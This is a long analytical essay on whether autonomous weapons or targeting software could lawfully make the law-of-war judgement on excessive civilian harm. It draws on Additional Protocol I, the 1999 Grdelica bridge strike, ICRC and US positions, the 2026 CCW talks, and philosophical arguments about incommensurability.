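# Whether autonomous weapons can replace military commanders or legal advisers in assessing excessive civilian harm

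## The rule against excessive civilian harm and the people who apply it

The law of war allows an armed force to attack a military target even when it expects to kill civilians, provided that the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage it expects to gain. Lawyers call this limit the proportionality rule. Military commanders must apply it before the strike, on incomplete information, often with advice from a military lawyer. Armed forces now have weapons that select their own targets and software that recommends targets, which raises the question of whether a machine could make this judgement in place of the commander or the lawyer.

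An air strike during NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Yugoslavia shows what the judgement involves. On 12 April, an aircraft launched two laser-guided bombs at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. NATO described the bridge as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A passenger train was crossing it at the time. According to the 2000 report of a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the person guiding the first bomb saw movement on the bridge too late to divert it, and the bomb cut a coach in half. With the bridge still standing, the operator aimed the second bomb at the far end, but the train had slid forward and that bomb hit it too. At least ten people died.

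The committee members agreed that the bridge was a lawful target and that the first bomb did not warrant an investigation. They disagreed about whether the second was reckless, but still advised against investigating it. The crew had seen no train before launching the first bomb, but by the time they launched the second, they knew they had hit one. Somebody then had to decide whether cutting that bridge on that morning justified the danger to the passengers. A fast enough sensor might have picked out the train sooner than a pilot watching a five-inch screen. Whether a machine could also have decided what the bridge was worth depends on what the rule requires.

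### The text and its elements

The rule comes from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that may be expected to cause incidental death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching such an attack. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the rule as customary law, binding on all states, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025.

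The delegates who negotiated the rule knew it was vague. Aurel Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025), recounts that some states opposed any such rule because writing it down would amount to permission to kill civilians, while others found the draft too uncertain and wanted to delete or narrow it. A third group replied that no army would obey an absolute ban where soldiers and civilians live side by side. The states agreed once the conference tied the rule to the precautions in Article 57.

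Each word in the formula is hard to interpret. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". That covers a single bomb, but a bomb is often part of a larger operation. Several states, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, hold that the advantage to consider is the one expected from the attack as a whole. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, who wrote a study of the rule for the think tank Chatham House, accepts this in *Joint Symposium* (2019), a series on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, provided the attacker also assesses civilian harm across the whole attack. An officer who counts the Grdelica bombs' contribution to cutting an entire supply route would then also have to count the civilians killed elsewhere along it.

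Harm is incidental when it results from an attack aimed at a military target. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful whatever it gains, so the rule does not apply to it. Luigi Daniele, a legal scholar, proposed a narrower meaning in 2024, under which harm stops being incidental, and the attack is unlawful outright, once an attacker expects to hit at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military ones. Sari rejects this and treats harm as incidental whenever it is an undesired consequence of an attack on a military objective, however large the harm. Sari has the stronger textual argument, since the treaty weighs harm against advantage and does not compare the numbers of civilian and military objects. The dispute matters for automation because Daniele's reading would add something close to a head count to the rule, which software can perform.

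Harm can count even if it is delayed. If a strike on a power station cuts off a hospital's electricity, the assessment may have to include patients who die a week later. Gillard includes any harm that would not occur but for the attack and that a reasonable attacker could foresee, however many causal steps separate the two. The one exception is harm that another party inflicts and that does not result from the attack's physical effects. The deaths of people whom the enemy uses as human shields therefore count, but deaths in a reprisal execution after the strike do not. Gillard would also include disease and, in principle, mental harm, although an attacker can seldom predict how a particular strike will affect the mental health of people who have been bombarded for months.

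Specialists commenting below Gillard's post disagreed most sharply about the word "expected". If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of killing no civilians and a 10 per cent chance of killing forty, Gillard's approach gives the forty deaths less weight because they are unlikely; plain multiplication would count them as four. A commenter signing as JS objected that to expect something is to believe strongly that it will happen, so this attacker expects no deaths. JS granted that discounting by probability was "mathematically coherent" but had never encountered it in deliberate targeting, and noted that the drafters had rejected the wording "which risks causing". The law scholar Adil Haque answered that on this view a 49 per cent chance of grossly excessive harm would not stop a strike. This is a serious problem, and it makes JS's reading hard to accept in full. A computer could apply either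 reading, but somebody would have to choose one first.

The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct". The ICRC takes this to mean substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains. One of NATO's declared aims in 1999 was to demonstrate how seriously it opposed Belgrade's aggression. That aim fits the phrase badly, whereas stopping supplies fits it well. The advantage also changes during a war. A bridge that carries ammunition on Monday may carry nothing of military importance by Friday, and two identical bridges can have very different military value on the same day.

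The treaty gives no number or ratio for "excessive" harm, and Gillard found no guidance on the term in military manuals either. The ICTY committee could settle the extreme cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby. In less extreme cases, the committee wrote, the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values". Gillard points out that courts also make such comparisons, for instance when they weigh a restriction on human rights against national security, and that commanders make them constantly. But the officers whom Chatham House consulted could not give an example of harm they would have judged excessive. The information was classified, and their forces often worked under policies stricter than the law, so they seldom approached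 the legal limit. Anyone who wanted to teach the rule to a person or a machine from past cases would find few public ones near that limit.

### Three tasks in one judgement

The commander therefore has three tasks: forecasting the civilian harm, valuing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. At Grdelica, this meant estimating how many people were on the train and what another bomb would do to them, judging what Serb forces in Kosovo would lose if the bridge fell, and weighing one against the other.

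The tasks differ in how their answers can be checked. Investigators can compare a forecast of civilian deaths with the number killed. They can sometimes compare the expected military advantage with what followed, but a commander values a target by its role in a plan, and much of that plan may never be recorded in a database. Investigators cannot determine from later observations whether ten civilian deaths were too many for destroying a bridge.

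Even forecasting involves judgment. The ICTY committee listed questions that remain after everyone has accepted the rule. What to include in the totals for civilian harm and military advantage, and over what period and area, affects the forecast and the valuation before any weighing starts. The decision on excess then involves settling the relative values of harm and advantage, and how much danger a commander must accept for friendly forces in order to spare civilians. NATO's pilots flew part of the 1999 campaign above 15,000 feet, where Yugoslav air defences could not reach them but where they might not be able to confirm a target with the naked eye. The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying that high, provided that commanders took practicable steps to tell military objects from civilian ones.

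Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions to reduce civilian harm, and the proportionality rule then applies to the harm that remains. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, where "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account military and humanitarian considerations. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and give an effective warning if circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

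An attack can therefore satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful. If using a smaller bomb or waiting ten minutes is feasible and would achieve the same military result with fewer deaths, the commander must choose that option, however valuable the target. Planners must also keep reviewing the attack, because Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend it when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive. This is why the crew's knowledge before the second bomb mattered so much. Computers are well suited to much of the work of precaution, such as checking a target against fresh images or comparing the blast of two warheads, and they could do all of that work without judging whether the harm was excessive.

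### The reasonable military commander

Since the rule has no fixed measure, reviewers need a standard for deciding whether a commander applied it properly. The ICTY committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and to injury to civilians. It also doubted that commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories would always agree. It said the values should be those of the "reasonable military commander". The committee conceded that there would be room for argument in close cases, but said that in many others reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

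This was advice to a prosecutor about opening investigations, and no court had tested it. Three years later, an ICTY trial chamber applied a somewhat different standard in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years while they sniped at and shelled the city. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties. This person need not be a soldier. Both standards judge the attacker by the harm that was foreseeable beforehand rather than the harm that resulted, and neither excuses a commander who ignores available information.

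The standard is awkward to automate because it allows a range of acceptable answers rather than a single correct one, at least in the cases where help would be most welcome. It also uses profession to determine whose values count. If lawyers and commanders weigh lives differently, as the committee supposed without offering data, a system trained on lawyers' answers would set a different threshold for excessive harm than one trained on commanders' answers.

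### Commander, legal adviser and the targeting cycle

The commander makes the decision and is responsible for setting up the intelligence effort behind it. The ICTY committee described the duty to verify targets as "high but not absolute" and said a commander must have an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about them. It also said that commanders and aircrew need some discretion over which resources to use. Responsibility is therefore shared. Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, and staff officers do most of the planning.

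The legal adviser has a narrower role than the commander. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the troops about them. It does not give the adviser a veto or require a lawyer for every platoon leader. An adviser may tell a commander that a strike would be unlawful, or that the file lacks evidence about who lives next to the target. The commander can overrule the advice and is responsible for the result. Replacing the adviser would therefore automate only the advice, and the decision to strike would be automated only if the commander were replaced.

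For planned strikes, commanders and legal advisers work within a procedure called the targeting cycle. It has six phases, though planners often return to earlier ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) is the American manual for it, and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2021) describes a very similar process.

| Phase | Work | Bearing on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander sets the goals of the operation | Yardstick for valuing military advantage |
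| 2. Target development | Staff identify, verify and rank targets | Duty to verify; legal review of proposed targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff compare weapons and their likely effects | Forecasting civilian harm; choosing means that reduce it |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves strikes and assigns units | Deciding whether the expected harm is excessive, with legal advice |
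| 5. Planning and execution | Units prepare and carry out the strike | Checking that the facts still hold; cancelling if they do not |
| 6. Assessment | Staff measure the results | Comparing actual harm with the forecast |

Lawyers can advise at any phase, though none is reserved for them. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, including of proportionality and precautions, and warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack. Specialists use a set method to prepare the collateral damage estimate, which gives the commander a forecast of harm, so other people have already chosen what to count before the commander weighs anything.

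The cycle covers only part of war. NATO excludes close combat from these procedures, which also do not limit lawful self-defence. A company commander under fire must still obey the proportionality rule, but may have only seconds to decide and no lawyer to consult. Software has been part of the slower process for some time. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave targeting automation its own appendix, next to the one on legal considerations.

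### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

This debate involves both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the reading matches a general target profile. It doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition, and so do some of the defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A weapon that only steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has chosen, is not autonomous in this sense. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides.

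For the proportionality rule, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in how much the human knows when making the judgement. The user of a decision-support system can look at a particular building at a particular hour and ask who is inside, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In the ICRC's view, humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, so the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active, before switching it on.

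According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, almost always with an operator who can intervene. Most of these uses are in areas without civilians, so there is little expected civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. The ICRC also reports growing interest in wider uses and a broader range of targets. In a city, the user would have to foresee every vehicle and passer-by that might be near a target hours later.

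A decision-support system at Grdelica could have flagged the train and left the crew to decide whether to release the second bomb. With an autonomous weapon, the commander could have decided before launch, for instance by ordering the weapon to abort whenever a train was on the bridge. The judgement would still have been human, but earlier and cruder. Alternatively, the weapon could have weighed the harm to the passengers against the value of destroying the bridge in the seconds available, in which case it would have replaced the commander in making the assessment.

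## Whether the law requires a human to make the judgement

Additional Protocol I neither permits nor forbids a machine to make the proportionality judgement. Its drafters, who finished in 1977, assumed that attackers were people. Lawyers who disagree about autonomous weapons therefore argue over what the wording implies, and different provisions support different answers.

Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in ordinary English means people. Article 51(5)(b) bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, without specifying who must expect it. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive, but the drafters did not specify to whom this must become apparent. Article 57(2)(a) therefore suggests that a person has to judge the attack,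 but from the other two provisions it can be argued that the attack only has to be lawful, however the attacker made sure of it.

### The ICRC's case for human approval of every strike

The ICRC bases its argument on the phrase "those who plan or decide". It reasons that states and armed groups act only through people, so when the law obliges a state to assess an attack, a person must do it. That person may leave technical tasks to machines, but may not hand over the judgement that the attack is lawful, and remains answerable for it. The ICRC also objects to saying that an autonomous weapon makes a "decision", because a human always decides to launch it.

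The ICRC must decide when an attack begins, and whether a weapon that strikes several times carries out one attack or many, before it can say when the user of such a weapon must make the judgement. It treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, and considers that all of these attacks begin when the weapon is activated.

The ICRC gives two reasons for treating activation as the start of the attack. The first is that humans must make the legal assessment and can only make it before activation, because afterwards the weapon acts without them. This assumes part of what the ICRC is trying to prove. If a machine could lawfully assess a strike, the attack would not need to start at activation. The second reason is stronger and does not rely on that assumption. Under Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, several rules that usually govern attacks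 apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine, long before a vehicle or a person sets it off.

This is why the ICRC wants the user to judge every possible strike in advance. For proportionality, the expected civilian harm from each strike that the user could reasonably foresee must not be excessive in relation to that strike's expected military advantage. A good average across the strikes is not enough. If a weapon will probably hit ninety-nine isolated radars and one radar beside a full school, where the harm would be excessive, the user may not activate it, however well the other ninety-nine strikes turn out.

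The ICRC asks users to account only for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, so its phrase "any and all possible strikes" sets a standard close to the one for an ordinary attack. The burden is still heavier than in an ordinary attack, because the set of foreseeable strikes grows with the size of the area, the hours of operation and the kinds of target. A weapon that detects utility trucks carrying soldiers may also detect the same model of truck carrying a fleeing family, while one that responds to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship.

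The ICRC therefore wants states to use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, to limit how long, how widely and how often they strike, and to keep them away from civilians. Because the last restriction leaves the commander almost no civilian harm to weigh, the ICRC's approach mostly prevents the proportionality problem from arising.

### One attack or many

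The ICRC's test depends on counting strikes separately, which conflicts with the approach of states that assess military advantage across the "attack as a whole". The ICRC lists ten such states and cites the American military's law of war manual for the same position.

Suppose a commander releases a weapon for three hours over a district where the enemy has eight rocket launchers. The commander expects it to destroy all eight and to kill twenty people at a market beside the last launcher. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the value of one launcher has to justify twenty deaths. If all the strikes together count as one attack, the commander weighs the twenty deaths against eight launchers and may well reach a different answer.

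The ICRC takes a position between the two. In its view, a commander may value a strike as part of a wider attack, provided that the attack is finite, with defined limits, and the strikes belong together. Its example is a group of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target, sent against radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system. Destroying one radar is worth more if the others will also be destroyed, and the commander may count that extra value when judging each strike. Strikes that share only a launch time must each be justified separately.

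This reading is sensible, but others are possible. The plural in Article 49's "acts of violence" fits counting each strike as an attack, but a state can answer that a bombing raid is also made up of many acts. Assessing the attack as a "whole" is difficult in practice because the user of an autonomous weapon may not know at activation how many strikes it will make. The commander in the example cannot count the value of eight launchers towards the market strike if the weapon might find only two.

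### Whether the attacker must decide case by case

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further than the ICRC in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). They borrow from administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. In many legal systems, an official who has discretion must exercise it. A licensing officer who rejects every applicant under a fixed rule, without considering exceptions, acts unlawfully even if the rule is a good one. Lieblich and Benvenisti treat warfare as another use of executive power over individuals, so they argue that a commander owes the people in danger a decision on their own case. In their view, an autonomous weapon cannot make that decision because its actions follow from earlier choices by programmers and commanders, so using it would be unlawful even if its strikes matched those of a careful officer.

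The treaty partly supports this argument. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and the duty to cancel an attack obliges attackers to reconsider. But neither provision imposes a general duty to decide every case afresh, and Lieblich and Benvenisti have to derive that duty from outside the law of war.

Weapons treaties are also evidence against Lieblich and Benvenisti's view. States have banned mines that a person sets off but have only restricted anti-vehicle mines, even though these carry out a decision that soldiers made when they buried them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The states that wrote these treaties evidently did not think that fixing a decision beforehand made a weapon unlawful in itself.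 Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer that diplomats accept the terms they can get, and that an anti-vehicle mine on a closed military road endangers far fewer civilians than a weapon searching a city.

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor and former army lawyer, takes the opposite view in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He argues that a weapon able to meet the law of war's standards for attacks is lawful, whether or not a person judged the particular strike. As the title suggests, requiring human judgement would also preserve human error. If software recognised ambulances more reliably than a tired officer, more people would die if the law required the officer to make the judgement.

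Jensen's reading fits Article 51(5)(b) well but Article 57(2)(a) less well, because the latter applies to "those who plan or decide" and a weapon cannot owe a legal duty. Jensen can reply that the commander who sends the weapon out decides upon the attack. I find nothing in the text that rules this out, but it still means that a person must decide something. The remaining disagreement with the ICRC is about how much that person must know about each strike before deciding.

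### Limits set in advance and the duty to cancel

A middle position would let people make the judgement beforehand and build it into the weapon's limits. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), both then at the US Naval War College, defend this position in *Out of the Loop* against calls for a ban. They point out that humans are involved even with a fully autonomous weapon, because somebody must program its parameters and somebody must decide to use it in a particular place. They doubted that machines would soon be able to judge a target's value on their own, so a commander would set a cautious maximum of civilian harm for each kind of target and adjust it as the battle changed.

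Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor who once worked for the ICRC, reached a similar position in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). Sassòli argued that the law binds people, and that people can meet their obligations through the criteria they give a machine. He was more worried about military advantage, which changes with the operations of both sides and with the attacker's own plans. Someone would have to update the weapon on those changes for as long as it was active.

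A limit of this kind applies one proportionality judgement to many attacks. A commander who allows up to three civilian deaths for a rocket launcher has decided that three deaths are not excessive for any launcher the weapon might find. That may be true while the launchers are shelling a town in the morning, but no longer true by the afternoon, when their crews have run out of rockets.

This arrangement is hardest to reconcile with the duty to cancel an attack in Article 57(2)(b). The ICRC's view is that advance instructions can never be enough precaution on their own, because the duty continues while the attack is under way. That argument is sound where the attacker can still get new information and act on it. But it cannot mean that every weapon must be recallable until impact, since armies have long fired shells that are not. The ICTY committee saw no grounds for investigating the first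 bomb at Grdelica, which the operator could no longer divert.

It matters which facts are likely to change between activation and impact, and who would notice. If a train enters the bridge, a sensor can detect it and the weapon can abort. The passive wording of Article 57(2)(b) supports Schmitt and Thurnher's position here, because it does not require a human to notice the change. If the enemy has rerouted its supplies and the bridge no longer matters, the weapon's sensors will not detect this. Headquarters might know, but it can act only if it can reach the weapon.

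The safeguard of having a commander update an autonomous weapon's limits is weakest in the conditions that make the weapon most useful. Schmitt and Thurnher argue for building these weapons partly because an enemy can jam the satellite link to a remotely operated aircraft, and because future combat may move too fast for human operators. A commander cannot update the limits of a weapon that is out of contact, and has no time to update them in a fight that is over in seconds.

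Designers could reduce the problem by making the weapon stop when it loses contact, or by making each set of limits expire after a short time. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines set a precedent by requiring certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC now asks for a similar safeguard, under which either a person can monitor the weapon and switch it off in time, or the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

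The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a remotely piloted drone could do the same job and let its operator call off the strike, the attacker may have to use the drone. This follows from the separate duty to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and it gives a commander a reason to prefer human supervision even if Jensen is right that the proportionality rule does not require it.

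Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, raises a difficulty for the ICRC. Attackers must verify that a target is military before they can assess proportionality, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military targets. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is military in law, and identifying the particular person or object the weapon is about to strike. The duty to verify applies to that particular person or object, so it continues until someone or something has made the identification. A user who has approved only a category, such as "enemy armoured vehicles in this valley", has not finished verifying any target within it.

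If Sari is right, the user cannot complete the proportionality assessment at activation either. The ICRC's two main claims, that humans must complete the legal assessment before activation and that they may not delegate any of it to a machine, then conflict. When a weapon finds its own targets, part of the verification must happen after activation, when only the machine is present. The ICRC's preference for objects that are military by nature reduces the conflict, since a tank seldom stops being a military target, but the people near the tank may still change from one minute to the next.

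Preset limits can therefore satisfy Article 57(2)(b) when the attack is brief, or when the weapon can detect some of the changes that matter and a commander can relay the others to it. They are much harder to defend when a weapon searches for targets in a populated area for hours without contact with a commander. These conclusions do not depend on how well a machine could assess the loss of civilian lives against military advantage, or on the moral arguments for leaving that task to people.

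### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has regulated autonomy in weapons since November 2012 through Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". Neither version specifies a level, and a level that is appropriate for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles may not be appropriate for a drone over a town.

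The directive applies mainly to design, testing and approval. It requires the department to build weapons that allow human judgement, but it does not require a person to make a new proportionality assessment before each strike. One provision is relevant to the duty to cancel an attack. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further input from an operator. This resembles the arrangement Schmitt and Thurnher describe, although it addresses weapons that go outside their limits rather than limits that have become outdated.

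The 2012 version of the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human". Sari, whose 2026 paper still uses the 2023 version, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so removing the word does not allow a machine to be the operator.

The department's *Law of War Manual*, which sets out its view of the law behind the policy, states that the rules on proportionality bind persons and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. This agrees with the first step of the ICRC's argument, but the manual does not add that the person must be satisfied about every possible strike.

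### What the Geneva group agreed in September 2026

States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. In 2019 their group of governmental experts agreed that human judgement "is essential" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. The statement counts against Jensen's view, but it was not binding, and it did not specify when a person must exercise judgement or what they must judge.

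The group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the next round of drafting. In 2025 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the phrase would allow people to exercise judgement indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Lieblich and Benvenisti disagree with Schmitt and Thurnher on this question.

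Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair then moved the requirement from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This gives Jensen's view some support, because a duty that plainly existed already could have stayed where it was. It does not prove that view, since a chair arranges a draft to win agreement.

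The July 2026 draft described in paragraph 36 how people were to exercise judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement by the campaign group to the final session, lists the main components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with the law
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
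- an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

These components fit advance limits combined with supervision better than a new human decision before each strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported them but also called for a ban on weapons that target people and for the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, which earlier drafts had contained but the July draft did not.

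The chair circulated a revised text on 3 September. He had adjusted paragraph 36 as a compromise and deleted another paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty. According to the transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Portugal reminded delegates that they were "not codifying or developing new international law". France likewise said that the text was not a treaty.

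The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Delegates and the chair referred to the agreed requirement as "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns, but here it qualifies only "judgment". On a strict reading, software could supply some of the control as long as a person supplies the judgement.

In den Bosch presented the report the following week and described the purpose of the requirement as "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also specifies how people are to exercise control and judgement. But human judgement here is a means of complying with the law, and a state could accept that and still claim that a judgement made at activation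 is enough.

Türkiye made the reservation explicit on the last day. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that paragraph 36(d) allowed autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Russia told the later meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute.

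The group's working definition excludes weapons that attack a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. The chair recorded that this exclusion covers, for example, a particular formation that the attackers have identified. If people approve only a category in advance, such as rocket launchers, and the system determines which ones to strike, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

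### The November 2026 decision

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported negotiations on binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing law was sufficient, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, which cites Reuters.

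Some delegations refused to accept the verb "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS carried in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Associated Press, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, gives the verb as "elaborate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also told reporters that the parties had a mandate "to elaborate within two years".

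*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that, under that mandate, government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028 and may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. The states that blocked such a mandate relied on existing law, so Article 57 remains the text that a commander's lawyer has to interpret, and its paragraph 2(b) does not specify who the observer is.

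## What human judgement may add to rules

Article 57 does not rule out a weapon that applies limits a commander has set, and Jensen would also allow a weapon to judge for itself whether civilian harm would be excessive. Many people who oppose this have reasons that do not depend on the treaty. Some argue that no machine is able to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and others that a machine should not do so even if it could. Writers often treat these objections as one, although a reply that refutes one may not refute the other.

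### No common unit

Some argue that a program cannot calculate whether civilian deaths are excessive, because it would have to express the deaths and the military advantage in the same unit, and nobody can say how many lives a bridge is worth. Philosophers call values with no common unit incommensurable. Wagner (2012) applied this point to autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*. He argued that machines are good at quantitative work, but the proportionality rule requires a qualitative judgement, and states still disagree about what the rule's elements mean. He thought it potentially naive to expect a calculation to give the right answer.

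Military gain and civilian harm are each hard to measure, as well as hard to compare. The Polish philosopher Zając (2023) points out that military staffs can usually estimate how many people a strike will kill, but seldom how many it will save. A strike mostly gains ground or weakens the enemy, and the value of either depends on the commander's plan. Civilian harm has no single unit either, since it includes injuries, lost homes and ruined monuments as well as deaths. Zając suggests that we would doubt the sanity of anyone who said that saving a life justifies making seven families homeless but not eight.

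Even when a commander weighs lives against lives, the comparison is only rough. Zając discusses a case from the law-of-war scholar Gary Solis, in which an American captain was under fire with two wounded men. The captain tried other ways of clearing a building and then fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. On that view, if the wounded men would have died without evacuation, two civilian deaths might be acceptable, but Zając concludes that six would not be. Hurka also says that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is not necessarily disproportionate, because the comparison cannot be so exact.

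People compare military advantage with civilian harm even though the two have no common unit, and a machine could copy their judgements. A hiring panel ranks candidates on talent and experience without a conversion rate between the two, and software can learn to imitate its rankings. Zając thinks reasonable people would nearly always agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive, and that killing one usually is not. If so, a machine does not need a common unit to get the clear cases right. The lack of a common unit rules out a neutral formula for human commanders as much as for machines.

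The reply leaves open whose comparisons the machine should copy. Wagner describes a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and then ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. The general reasoned that the civilians should have known the compound was now a target, because insurgents had been coming and going with their weapons in plain view. Wagner finds this debatable at the very least, and asks whose analysis programmers should turn into code. If a general's reasoning is bad, a program that copied it would repeat the mistake at every compound it assessed, not just one.

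Sorting harm and advantage into categories does not remove disagreement about what counts as excessive. The military lawyer J.D. Wright proposed rating civilian harm and military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives nine combinations. An attack with substantial advantage and marginal harm would be allowed, and one with marginal advantage and substantial harm would not. An attack would also be allowed when the ratings are equal, although Wright advises holding back in a counterinsurgency. Zając objects that officers would then argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

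Haque proposes a more promising rule, which is to refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A machine that followed it would only have to identify the clearly proportionate attacks and refrain from the rest. This could be a serious military disadvantage, since on the usual reading the law lets an attacker proceed when proportionality is in doubt. But programmers would avoid the hardest comparisons, and civilians would benefit in doubtful cases.

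### Cases no rule foresaw

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that moral judgement is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody can reduce it to a complete list of principles. John Danaher, in *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), sets out their argument in three steps:

1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable.
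2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement responds to the particular situation and does not work from general principles at all. Other philosophers keep the principles but say that a person already needs judgement to apply them.

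For a bridge like the one at Grdelica, a planner might write the rule "do not bomb while a passenger train is on the bridge". The rule works until the enemy starts moving troops in passenger coaches. The planner adds an exception for troop trains, and then a train arrives with soldiers in two coaches and fleeing families in six. The planner can write a rule for that train too, but only after somebody has seen that the old rule gives the wrong answer.

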